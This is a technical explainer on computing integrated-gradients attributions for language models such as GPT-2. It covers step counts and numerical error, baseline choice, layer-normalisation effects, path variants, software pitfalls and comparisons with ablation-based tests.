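With $m$ steps, the right-endpoint total is $4 + 6/m + 2/m^2$ and the midpoint total is $4 - 1/m^2$. To come within 5% of the correct total of 4, the right-endpoint rule needs 31 steps and the midpoint rule needs 3. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the right-endpoint rule but divides the error of the midpoint rule by four. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a gap that also roughly halves at each doubling, for a variant of the method on synthetic numerical data.

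Gauss–Legendre quadrature is even more accurate on smooth functions because it spaces the points unevenly. Here, two points give exactly 4. On a real model the advantage may be smaller, because normalisation layers can make the gradient change abruptly near a baseline of zeros.

### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues compute the scores with a formula that evaluates the gradient at the right endpoint of each step. In their experience, 20 to 300 steps brought the total of the scores within 5% of the correct value, and they advised users to check the total and add steps if it was off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because that network was highly nonlinear. This advice dates from 2017, before GPT-2 existed, and the recommendation to check the total is now more useful than the specific step counts.

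Even a 5% tolerance may be too loose for individual tokens. In the earlier example, the scores of the 17 positions in the milk sentence have to add up to 3.74, so the average score is 0.22. A gap of 5% of the total is 0.19, nearly as much as the average token's score.

Aghababaei and colleagues measured the gap as a fraction of the correct total for a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from the same period as GPT-2. They tried 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 steps and chose 300, since more steps brought little further improvement. They also removed the highest-scoring words and measured the change in the output. The results were almost identical for every step count they tried, so this test can't show whether the integral is accurate. Fifty steps may therefore be enough for someone who only wants to know which words score highest.

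Using fewer steps can change the conclusions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies the method inside a model and reports a difference in how similar two sets of attributions are. With one step, the difference is 0.06 and its confidence interval includes zero. The difference is 0.10 with two or three steps, 0.31 with four, and 0.26 with the seven used for the main result.

The effect of the number of steps also depends on the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a benchmark that tests whether a method finds the internal components a model needs for a task. Raising the number of steps from the default to 10 increases the average benchmark score from 0.29 to 0.47, and 30 steps give 0.46. On the task of picking the right name, as in the milk sentence, GPT-2's score barely changes, from 0.38 to 0.39, while a Qwen model's score rises from 0.06 to 0.43. A step count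 that works for GPT-2 therefore needs to be checked again on another model.

Recent papers mostly use between 5 and 50 steps. At the low end, *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) scores connections between internal features in GPT-2 small and in a toy model. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) scores edits to the middle layer of two larger models.

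| Source | What receives a score | Steps | Evidence on numerical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillingham and colleagues | Links between internal features | 5 | Repeated with other data samples; no gap |
| *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* | Parts added to a model by fine-tuning | 7 | Results for 1 to 6 steps |
| Aswal and Hudelot | Hidden states at each token's position | 12 | Gap "within tolerance" |
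| Im and colleagues | Edits to a middle layer | 16 | No gap in the main text |
| *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* | Input tokens | 50 | No gap in the main text |
| Aghababaei and colleagues | Input tokens | 300 | Gap for 50 to 1,000 steps |

These counts aren't directly comparable, because the path between two states of a middle layer may be easier to integrate than the path from a baseline to the input embeddings. The evidence in the last column also varies in strength. Fillingham and colleagues got nearly identical scores from a second random sample of data, but this doesn't show that they used enough steps, because using too few would produce the same kind of error in both samples.

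### What a small gap leaves open

A large gap always means that something is wrong with the calculation. Achara and colleagues found large gaps in four test questions even though the token rankings were stable. They first used a randomised version of integrated gradients that samples points along the path. With a baseline of zeros, taking more samples left the order of the tokens nearly unchanged, with a median rank correlation of 0.98, but the median gap was 0.64, for a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1. With matching questions as baselines, the median gap was 0.014, and ordinary integrated gradients with more points and 32-bit arithmetic reduced it to about 0.00001 or less.

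A small gap is weaker evidence, because errors in different scores can cancel. For $F(u, v) = u^2 + 2v - v^2$, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the exact scores are 1 and 1. Four right-endpoint steps give 1.25 and 0.75, which add up to the correct total of 2. The gap is zero for any number of steps, even one, which gives scores of 2 and 0. Rescaling the scores to match the total would have fully corrected the earlier example, but it leaves these scores unchanged.

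The remedy is to double the number of steps and compare the individual scores. Achara and colleagues make a similar comparison and limit how much the two sets of scores may differ. Among other conditions, the length of the difference between the two score vectors may be at most 10% of the length of one of them. They describe these thresholds as practical choices for their study.

The gap also doesn't show whether the calculation explains the intended quantity. GPT-2's output at each position predicts the next token, so code that reads the logits one position too late explains the wrong prediction, even if the scores satisfy completeness perfectly. The gap can miss errors in the baseline too. In one of Achara and colleagues' examples, adding a test result to a medical question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. But when they adjusted the question without the result to serve as a baseline,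 uncertainty was 0.003 higher with the result than at the baseline. The scores added up to that small increase almost exactly. Running the model on the baseline text with and without the adjustment reveals the problem before any attribution.

### Time and memory

With $m$ steps, integrated gradients takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, plus two forward passes for the gap. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A backward pass needs about as many if it computes gradients only for the input, not the weights. For 17 positions and 50 steps, this is about 0.4 trillion operations on GPT-2 small and 24 trillion on a model with 7 billion parameters. A current graphics processor (GPU) can do the GPT-2 small computation in a fraction of a second. Aghababaei and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds per text with 300 steps, on texts of at most 14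 tokens.

Memory is more likely to be the obstacle for larger models. GPT-2 small's weights take up 0.5 GB at 32-bit precision, while a 7-billion-parameter model's take up 14 GB at 16-bit precision. The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which grow with the length of the prompt and the number of points in a batch. For one short sentence on GPT-2, these results take up tens of megabytes at most, so the model can process all 50 points in one batch. For prompts of up to 512 tokens, Achara and colleagues processed eight points at a time on a 3-billion-parameter model and two at a time on a 7-billion-parameter one, using GPUs with at most 24 GiB of memory. Smaller batches give the same scores, apart from rounding, because the program only has to add up the gradients.

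Lower precision saves memory but can cause numerical errors. One of Achara and colleagues' calculations on the larger model produced infinite or undefined values in one 16-bit format (FP16) but normal values in another (BF16). A tutorial for Captum, the open-source library that Miglani and colleagues describe, loads a Llama 2 model with 4-bit weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this cuts the weights from 26 GB to about 6.5 GB. The scores then apply to the compressed model, whose outputs can differ from the original's.

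Averaging over many baselines multiplies the computation. For one question and 128 baselines, Achara and colleagues' final calculation used 73,216 points, with 512 for each baseline except the five hardest, which used 2,048 each.

### Software and common mistakes

Captum handles the interpolation, the passes through the model and the sum over the embedding. Applied to GPT-2 as loaded with Hugging Face's software, the tutorial's pattern looks like this, where `wte` is the table of token embeddings:

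```
lig = LayerIntegratedGradients(model, model.transformer.wte)
explainer = LLMGradientAttribution(lig, tokenizer)
result = explainer.attribute(TextTokenInput(prompt, tokenizer), target=" Mary")
```

According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, this explains the log-probability of each output token and of the whole output. If the user doesn't supply a target, the model generates one. Subtracting the scores for " John" from those for " Mary" gives the contrast between the two tokens. Extra arguments, such as the number of steps, are passed to the underlying method. The result object contains the scores and the tokens but has no field for the completeness gap, so the user must compute it separately.

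Inseq, which loads GPT-2 and integrated gradients in one line, builds on Captum's methods and focuses on gradient-based scores for individual tokens. With any such library, it is worth checking whether it returns signed sums or lengths, and whether it rescales them.

In the PyTorch forum thread *Integrated Gradients and Text Generation*, a user reports that all the scores for GPT-2's input were zero. The thread doesn't establish the cause. One common cause is differentiating with respect to the token IDs, because the embedding lookup blocks the gradient. Another is a baseline identical to the input, which makes $x - x'$ zero everywhere. The gap between the sum of the scores and the difference in outputs distinguishes the two causes, since it equals the full difference in the first case and is zero in the second, where the outputs are identical.

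Other mistakes produce plausible scores:

- A target of "Mary" without the leading space explains a different prediction.
- Token number 0 in GPT-2's vocabulary is an exclamation mark. A baseline of zeros among the token numbers is therefore a row of exclamation marks, not a block of zero embeddings.
- Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, has to be off. Otherwise each pass runs a slightly different model, and the gap may not shrink as the steps increase.
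- A sum that includes both ends of the path has one more point than it has steps. The formula printed by Aghababaei and colleagues adds up $N + 1$ gradients but divides by $N$, which would make every score of a linear model too high by a factor of $1 + 1/N$. With 300 steps that is only 0.3%, but with 5 steps it would be 20%.

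## Choosing the baseline and the path

For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline, which is a valid input that people also see as the absence of any object. Text has no obvious counterpart. No GPT-2 token has an embedding of 768 zeros, and the points between embeddings generally don't correspond to tokens either. GPT-2 wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them are extrapolations.

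The baseline also determines what the scores add up to. For the milk sentence, the total was 3.74 with a baseline whose logit difference was −1, but it would be 2.74 with one whose logit difference was 0. Both sets of scores would satisfy completeness, but each would measure the change from a different baseline.

### Candidates for GPT-2

| Baseline | What the scores explain | Problem in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
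| Zero vectors | The change from the output with the word embeddings switched off | Matches no text |
| End-of-text token | The change from the output for a row of document boundaries | Carries information of its own |
| Padding token | The change from the output for filler | GPT-2 has no such token |
| Mask token | The change from the output when every word is hidden | GPT-2 has no such token |
| Mean embedding | The effect of each token compared with an average one | Matches no token |
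| Matched prompt | Why this prompt and that one give different outputs | Tokens that both prompts share score 0 |

Bau Lab adds random text to the list and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

GPT-2's only special token is the end-of-text marker, which separated documents in its training data. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) recommend mask tokens for other models and suggest padding tokens instead for GPT models, though the second paper also allows zero vectors. But GPT-2 was trained with neither a mask token nor a padding token. Software that needs a padding token for GPT-2 usually reuses the end-of-text marker, and the alternative is to add an untrained row to the embedding table.

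The end-of-text marker is at least a real GPT-2 token, but it signals the start of a new document, and a long row of markers would be unusual in training data. It may also distort attention. Many language models direct much of their attention to the first few positions regardless of their content, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Jacobian Scopes* avoided using start and end markers as filler in one experiment because they can act as sinks.

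A matched prompt is the only candidate that is ordinary text. For the milk sentence it could be "After Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a bottle of milk to". If the target is the logit difference between " Mary" and " John", the scores divide the change in that difference among the three positions where the names differ. All other positions score 0, including "store", which may affect the prediction but is the same in both prompts. Achara and colleagues used matched questions as baselines and got much smaller completeness gaps than with zeros.

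If the prompt and the baseline differ in only one token, integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to that token. Two forward passes are then enough to find its score, without computing gradients.

It makes sense to keep the start-of-text marker in any baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers of their translation system when they set the other embeddings to zero. Aghababaei and colleagues also kept their model's special tokens and varied only the rest, so the special tokens score 0.

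### Zero vectors or a trained mask

Sundararajan and colleagues used a zero embedding vector as the baseline for text, though they conceded that it isn't a valid text input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small length, so in the limit an embedding of length zero would stand for a word of no importance. They reported that this baseline worked well on their two text models, a convolutional network that classified questions and a recurrent network that translated.

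"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also recommends a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores explain the output itself. A near-zero output isn't enough, because a tiny, designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect that change. The condition also doesn't suit every target in a language model. A log-probability of 0 means complete certainty, so a baseline that reached it for " Mary" would itself be informative.

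*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) rejects zero vectors altogether, arguing that removing a token is only meaningful if the model has learned what "no information at this position" looks like. Zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks don't meet that condition in an ordinary model, so the measured change partly reflects how the model extrapolates. GPT-2, for example, never learned to represent a missing token, because training on next-token prediction normally involves no masking.

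One remedy is to build the baseline into the model's training. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, learned to reconstruct text in which a mask replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all. To score a token, one replaces it with the mask and records the change in the output logit.

The argument for a mask baseline seems right about the endpoint. It supports integrated gradients less well, because even Steerling-8B was never trained on a point halfway between a mask and a word. It also doesn't fully justify the mask baseline for older models with a mask token. BERT, a 2018 model that uses context from both directions, was trained with about 15% of its tokens selected for prediction and most of those masked, so a sentence made up entirely of masks is far from its training data.

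One could fine-tune GPT-2 on text with randomly masked tokens, and Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for other models. The scores would then describe the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different tokens than the original model does.

### What layer normalisation does to a path from zero

GPT-2 normalises the vector at every position before each attention and feed-forward part. It subtracts the average of the vector's 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so scaling the whole vector up or down barely changes the result. The model first adds a small constant $e$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

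On a path from an all-zero baseline, the vector at each position is the real one multiplied by $a$, which goes from 0 to 1. A number that lies one standard deviation $s$ above the average then becomes

$$g(a) = \frac{a s}{\sqrt{a^2 s^2 + e}}$$

GPT-2 uses $e = 0.00001$. Assuming a variance of $s^2 = 0.02$, the function reaches 0.667 at $a = 0.02$ and 0.976 at $a = 0.1$, and its final value is nearly 1. The first layer therefore receives nearly its normal input for the last nine tenths of the path, and most of the change happens in the first 2%.

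Evenly spaced points can easily miss the steep part of $g$ near $a = 0$. The derivative of $g$ is about 45 at $a = 0$, but a 50-step right-endpoint sum first evaluates it at $a = 0.02$, where it is 18.5. The exact integral of the derivative is 0.9998.

| Where the gradient is evaluated | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints, even steps | 20 | 0.19 |
| Right endpoints, even steps | 50 | 0.56 |
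| Right endpoints, even steps | 300 | 0.93 |
| Midpoints, even steps | 50 | 0.99 |
| Right endpoints, steps concentrated near the start | 50 | 1.00 |

With 300 right-endpoint steps, the most that Sundararajan and colleagues normally needed, the sum is still off by 7% of the total. The last row uses $a = t^2$ with equal steps in $t$, which puts seven of the 50 points below $a = 0.02$. Each gradient must then be multiplied by $2t$ because of the chain rule.

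If the baseline keeps the position vectors, the vector entering the first normalisation is the position vector plus $a$ times the token embedding, so its variance never gets close to zero. Suppose the position vector has a variance of 0.01 and is uncorrelated with the token embedding. The token's part of the normalised vector then reaches half its final size at $a = 0.32$, compared with $a = 0.013$ before, and 50 right-endpoint steps come within 1.4% of the total. A baseline made of real tokens has a similar advantage, because the standard deviation halfway between two uncorrelated embeddings of equal variance is still 71% of its value at either end.

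This calculation covers only the first normalisation. Later ones act on the embedding plus the earlier layers' output, which isn't zero even when the embedding is, so the curve for the whole model may be gentler or more irregular. Plotting the target score against $a$ shows where the change happens for a given prompt.

Using more points, or placing them better, makes the estimate of the integral more accurate but doesn't change what the scores measure. In the all-zero example, two thirds of the exact total still comes from the first 2% of the path, where the input is close to zero. The calculation also weakens the 2017 argument for an all-zero baseline, because a model that cancels the length of its input can't use that length as a simple measure of importance.

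### The objection in *Jacobian Scopes*

*Jacobian Scopes* concludes that path integration "performs poorly for LLMs" because so much of the path lies outside what the model was trained on. Its appendix starts with one passage about a person, given to the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The plain gradient for the next word "liberal" highlights the token "Columbia". Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives far more weight to the passage's first tokens and obscures "Columbia".

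To find the cause, *Jacobian Scopes* plots the length of each token's gradient at several points along the path. Near $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradients are large and concentrated on the earliest positions, a pattern the paper attributes to attention sinks. Further along, the longest gradients often belong to function words such as "and". The pattern approaches that of the plain gradient only towards the end of the path.

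The way the scores are computed may account for part of this. *Jacobian Scopes* scores tokens by vector length, not by the signed sum. The difference matters most when a model ignores the scale of its input. A simple function of this kind is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

With an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient at a fraction $a$ of the path is $0.354/a$ for $x_1$ and $-0.354/a$ for $x_2$. The two cancel in the signed sum because $F$ doesn't change as $a$ grows. But the length of the gradient is $0.5/a$, so it is 20 times as large at $a = 0.05$ as at the real input. We would therefore expect a model with normalisation layers to have large gradients near the baseline. A score based on length counts these gradients, while a signed sum largely cancels them. The appendix doesn't show signed sums, so we don't know whether they would have highlighted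 "Columbia".

A broader benchmark covers six models and two datasets, with 1,000 passages from each. In one dataset, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and in the other, the last word of a translation from German. The test replaces the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measures how far the log-probability of the correct word falls. Integrated gradients has the best average in only one of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, translation with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

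Comparing integrated gradients with the plain gradient multiplied by the input, also scored by length, isolates the effect of the path. Integrated gradients does worse in six combinations, about equally well in five and better in one. All four Qwen results are near ties. On the smaller Gemma model, integrated gradients does much worse on the story passages, scoring −0.69 against −1.56, where lower is better. But when the test replaces removed tokens with padding tokens instead of zeros, the scores are −0.81 and −0.80. The choice of filler therefore accounts for the whole difference on that Gemma model, but a large difference remains on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

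The benchmark also uses 20 right-endpoint steps, the setting that recovered only 0.19 of the total in the example above. Its models have different embedding sizes, so that figure doesn't apply to them, but *Jacobian Scopes* doesn't report the completeness gap, so a large error can't be ruled out. The first of the 20 points is at 0.05, so the benchmark doesn't sample the region near 0.01 that the appendix identifies as the source of the problem.

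The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that integrating along a path rarely improves on the plain gradient when the method uses a zero baseline, 20 coarse steps and scores based on length. GPT-2 may be a more favourable case because it adds a position vector to the embedding. Llama, Qwen and Gemma encode position inside attention instead, so a zero baseline sends zeros into their first normalisation.

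### Paths that stay close to words

If the trouble is that the straight line runs through empty space, one repair is to bend it towards real words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, build such a path for each word separately, starting at the word and working back to the baseline:

1. Look up the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table (500 in their main setting).
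2. Choose one of them as an anchor. One rule picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3, and the other picks the neighbour with the most numbers already in the right range.
3. Adjust the anchor so that each of its numbers lies between the word's value and the baseline's. If the word has 0.8 and the baseline 0, an anchor value of 0.5 stays. An anchor value of 0.9 is out of range, so the algorithm replaces it with the word's own value moved 1/30 of the way to the baseline, or 0.773, if there are 30 steps.
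4. Add the adjusted point to the path and repeat from the anchor.

The score of each number is then the sum of its gradients along the path, each multiplied by the distance to the next point.

The adjustment moves the points closer to words, though they still aren't words. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average distance to the nearest word falls from 0.344 to about 0.228. Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three BERT-type models and three datasets of film reviews, with each model trained to classify the reviews' sentiment. It beat integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. People who ranked the explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets also preferred it, though a convincing explanation can still misdescribe the model.

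Choosing anchors carefully seems to contribute little. With anchors drawn at random from the vocabulary, the method still achieved about 90% of its improvement over integrated gradients on one dataset and 65% on another.

The discretized method is still a path method, so with an exact integral it keeps completeness, linearity and dummy. It loses symmetry because its path can bend even where symmetry requires a straight line. Adding steps, the usual remedy for numerical error, also stops working. Going from 10 to 300 steps reduced the completeness gap from 8.1% to 0.7% for ordinary integrated gradients, but raised it from 2.3% to 11% for the discretized method. There, more steps mean more anchors, which make the path different and longer. Sanyal and Ren instead keep the path and insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Doing this three times cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%.

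Sinha Roy and Kundu object that the anchors can bunch together or lie far from the straight line. Their uniform version places equally spaced points on the line, then picks an anchor near each point and adjusts it in the same way. In their tests, the median completeness gap was between 15% and 31%, compared with 30% to 110% for the discretized method. Both ranges are far above the usual 5%. With the same number of steps, the uniform version took six times as long as integrated gradients.

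### The baseline matters more than the bend

Sanyal and Ren used a padding token as the baseline. Enguehard repeated the comparison with a mask token and found that the discretized method lost its advantage. The table shows results on one of the film review datasets. Each number is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class after deleting the 20% of words with the highest scores, so higher is better.

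| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Changing the baseline improved ordinary integrated gradients much more than bending the path did. Gradient times input, in the first row, is a control. It has no baseline, so its results should stay the same, as they do here. Its results do change with the baseline token on another of Enguehard's measures, which replaces words instead of deleting them. This suggests that the test itself changed with the baseline, so the deletion results are safer to compare.

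The same issue affects the uniform version. Sinha Roy and Kundu gave it a mask baseline, but their results for integrated gradients on this dataset match those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. On DistilBERT, the uniform version scores 0.389 on the deletion measure, better than integrated gradients at 0.248, but Enguehard's ordinary integrated gradients with a mask baseline reaches 0.445. These numbers give little support for Bau Lab's rating of the uniform version as the most accurate gradient method for text.

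Why masks do better is less clear. Enguehard argues that the padding embedding is untrained and so may lie near a particular word by chance, while the mask embedding has been trained to stand in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest instead that training may have altered the padding embedding. They show that their model's output was closer to neutral for masks than for padding with sequences of 100 tokens (0.07 versus 1.12), but nearly the same for a single token (1.36 versus 1.40).

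None of these experiments included GPT-2, which has neither token. The lesson to compare baselines before trying a more complicated path still applies.

### One token at a time

Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients, addresses a different weakness of the path. Ordinary integrated gradients fades in all the words together, so no word is intact in any intermediate sentence. The sequential method moves one word at a time along a straight line from the mask embedding to the word's own embedding, while keeping the other words at their real values. It then sums the attributions across each word's embedding dimensions and divides the resulting scores by the norm of the score vector.

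The running time grows with the number of words because each word needs its own path. Processing 2,000 long reviews with BERT took about five days on a single GPU. With 10 steps per word, the method still did better on the deletion measure than integrated gradients with 250 steps (0.373 against 0.352). The two take about the same time on 25-word sentences.

Its attribution scores don't add up to the difference in target score between the prompt and a fully masked baseline. The final division also breaks linearity, as it does in the uniform version. For example, doubling the target score leaves the attribution scores unchanged.

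Enguehard writes that symmetry fails too, but the example given doesn't show it. If a function treats two words interchangeably and the words are the same, masking either one has the same effect, so they get equal scores. But symmetry can fail between individual numbers. Let $F = abc$, where $a$ and $b$ belong to one word and $c$ to another, and all three go from 0 to 1. Swapping $a$ and $c$ never changes $F$, but before the division $a$ scores 0.5, because $b$ rises with it, while $c$ scores 1, because $a$ and $b$ are already at 1.

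Completeness does hold for each word separately. Before the division, which doesn't affect the ranking, a word's score equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that one word masked. Two forward passes give this number, with no path or gradients. For a sentence of 25 words, 26 forward passes give every score exactly, while the sequential method with 50 steps needs 1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes to approximate them.

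Enguehard attributes the method's success to intermediate sentences that stay close to the original meaning. A simpler explanation is that its scores measure the effects of masking single words, and the tests measure the effects of masking or deleting high-scoring words. With GPT-2, the same calculation means replacing one token at a time with a stand-in for a mask and recording the change in the target score.

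## Testing the scores against what tokens do to the output

Suppose a prompt contains a question and states the answer in two places. The model needs the question and at least one of the two statements. Let $a$ be 1 if the question is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ and $c$ do the same for the two statements. The model's score for the right answer could then be

$$F = a(b + c - bc)$$

On the straight path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three inputs equal $\alpha$. The slope for $a$ is $2\alpha - \alpha^2$, which averages 2/3, and the slope for $b$ is $\alpha - \alpha^2$, which averages 1/6. Integrated gradients therefore gives scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Removing one input at a time lowers $F$ by 1, 0 and 0. The last two values are 0 because each statement makes up for the loss of the other.

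Both calculations are correct. Removal measures the effect of losing one input while the others stay. Integrated gradients divides the whole rise from the baseline among the inputs, and that rise requires at least one of the statements. For this function the scores equal the Shapley values, as they do for any function linear in each input separately. Of the six orders for adding the inputs, adding $b$ changes the output in only one, where it comes after $a$ and before $c$.

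The rankings can differ too. Add a minor token $d$ that contributes 0.1 on its own:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Drop when removed alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is a common way to compare two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Here it is 0.33 even though both rows are exact, so a low correlation with ablation does not prove that attribution scores are wrong.

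Tests that delete the highest-scoring tokens have a related problem, because which ranking does better depends on how many tokens the test deletes. If the test keeps $a$ and deletes only the highest-ranked of the other tokens, that token is a statement under integrated gradients, and $F$ doesn't change. Under the ranking from single removals, it is $d$, and $F$ falls by 0.1. If the test deletes the top two instead, they are both statements under integrated gradients, and $F$ falls by 1. Under the ranking from single removals, they are $d$ and one statement, and $F$ still falls by only 0.1.

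### A direct comparison with ablation

Im and colleagues compared integrated gradients with ablation in October 2026, but they scored edits to a model's internal activations rather than input tokens. Their prompts describe a moral dilemma and ask whether its author is in the wrong. One version of each prompt adds that the user thinks the author is in the wrong. The edit is a vector that a small trained network adds to the model's middle-layer state at every position, so that the model responds to one version as it would to the other.

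The target score is how much closer the edits bring the model's next-token probabilities to the intended ones. Integrated gradients divides this improvement among the edits, using gradients along a path from no edits to full edits. Ablation removes a single edit and reruns the later layers. For each response, Im and colleagues compared the two methods on ten edits, five with the largest attribution scores and five chosen at random. The table gives the median rank correlation between the attribution scores and the effects of ablation.

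| Score | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit alone | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP, which uses a modified gradient at one point | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients clearly did better than the alternatives, but the choice of edits makes high correlations easier to reach. A method that could tell five large effects from five small ones but ordered the edits within each group at random would have an expected rank correlation of 0.76, more than either result in the table. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of whether the method can rank the important edits among themselves. The correlations were lower over all tokens. Im and colleagues suspect this is because most scores are close to zero and noise determines their order.

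The conditions were also favourable because the baseline, a model without edits, is a normal state of the model, and ablation resets an edit to that same state. For input tokens, the baseline is often something the model never saw in training, and ablation may replace a token with something other than that baseline.

Many of the high scores fell on tokens that look irrelevant. In Gemma's responses, 29.5% of the four-space indents were among the top 5% of scores. To check whether such positions matter, Im and colleagues used the original model, without the trained edits, and copied its activations at the question and at filler tokens from one version of the prompt into the other. This closed 16.2% of the gap between the two output distributions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across the sets of positions they tried, the effect was 2.3 to 8.1 times that of copying activations at the same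 number of random positions.

A high score on whitespace is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but it doesn't show that the spaces in the text mattered. By the middle layers, the state at a space also holds information that attention has gathered from earlier tokens.

### Finding the example that settles the rule

When a classifier has learned to rely on inserted tokens, researchers know which tokens should score highly and, at least in principle, don't have to choose an ablation. In 2021, Bastings and colleagues used such classifiers to test attribution methods on BERT and on LSTMs, an older type of network. Some popular configurations did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts, while the length of the gradient, a score that many considered too simple, worked very well for BERT.

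*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models that learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Nearly all the examples fit two rules, as when "aa" becomes "aaaa", which could mean adding two letters or doubling their number. One example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", fits only the first rule, and the model needs it to answer a new case correctly. A good method should rank this example first, or at least in the top two, since the model has to compare it with another example.

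The tests covered six tasks and six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. One task only required looking up a value given earlier in the prompt. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models to solve the tasks and analysed only correct answers. An example's score was the sum of its tokens' scores. With ten examples, random guessing would rank the decisive one first 10% of the time.

Blocking the model's attention to one example at a time worked best overall. Among the gradient methods, the length of the plain gradient usually worked best, and integrated gradients was the least accurate on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues used a baseline of zeros. They also tried padding tokens on the smallest model, which made the results worse. By contrast, Bastings and colleagues had found little difference between zeros and padding for BERT, and better results with a mask token.

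The comparison wasn't entirely even because the methods had different targets. For integrated gradients, the target was the probability of the correct answer. For the other methods, it was that probability minus the probability of the answer under the wrong rule. Integrated gradients could therefore credit tokens that only show what an answer looks like, such as a letter string or "True" or "False", when taking the difference would have cancelled that credit. The results count against integrated gradients in this configuration, but they don't show how it would have performed with the same target as the other methods.

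The planted answer was also often wrong. Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example and found that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a default rule for most tasks.

| Task | Correct without the decisive example, rule A | Same, rule B | Decisive example ranked first by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Verb tense or article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
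| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |
| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |

In the top row's task, the model already assumes rule A, so it doesn't need the decisive example in the half of cases where rule A is correct. A faithful method would rank that example first in the other half, and by chance in about a tenth of the cases where rule A is correct, for a total of 55%. Removal scored 56%. The same reasoning roughly fits the tense task but not the adjective task, where the default was weaker and removal did no better. A faithful method can therefore score near 50% because the answer key is flawed, so the test is better for comparing methods than for judging any of them in absolute terms.

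Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model to name the most helpful example tended to work better, especially on the lookup task and the one in the top row of the table. A method's success on a small model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a large one, and even the smallest model here has about 21 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. But when Ye and colleagues went from 10 to 100 examples on the smallest model, gradient methods held steady or improved, even though the chance of guessing correctly fell from 10% to 1%.

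All methods performed close to chance when a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reasoned step by step before answering. Integrated gradients ranked the decisive example first in 8.9% of cases, and removal did so in 11.3%. The methods were used to explain only the final answer, with the written reasoning held fixed. That reasoning may already contain what the model learned from the decisive example, so removing the example changes little. Consistent with this, removal gave 82% of its total score to the reasoning, compared with 43% for integrated gradients. Measuring how the example shaped the reasoning would require explaining why the model produced the reasoning tokens as well.

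### A password in a long document

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hide a made-up password in a long, unrelated text and ask the model to repeat it. They measure how much of a method's total score falls on the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the final question, and count any score on the unrelated text as an error.

Seven methods, tested mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, assigned more than half of the total attribution to filler even in the shortest prompts. In prompts of 10,000 tokens, the share could exceed 90%. Much of it went to function words and punctuation. The tests included two methods related to integrated gradients, the gradient's length and the gradient multiplied by the input, but not integrated gradients itself, so the result is only indirect evidence about it.

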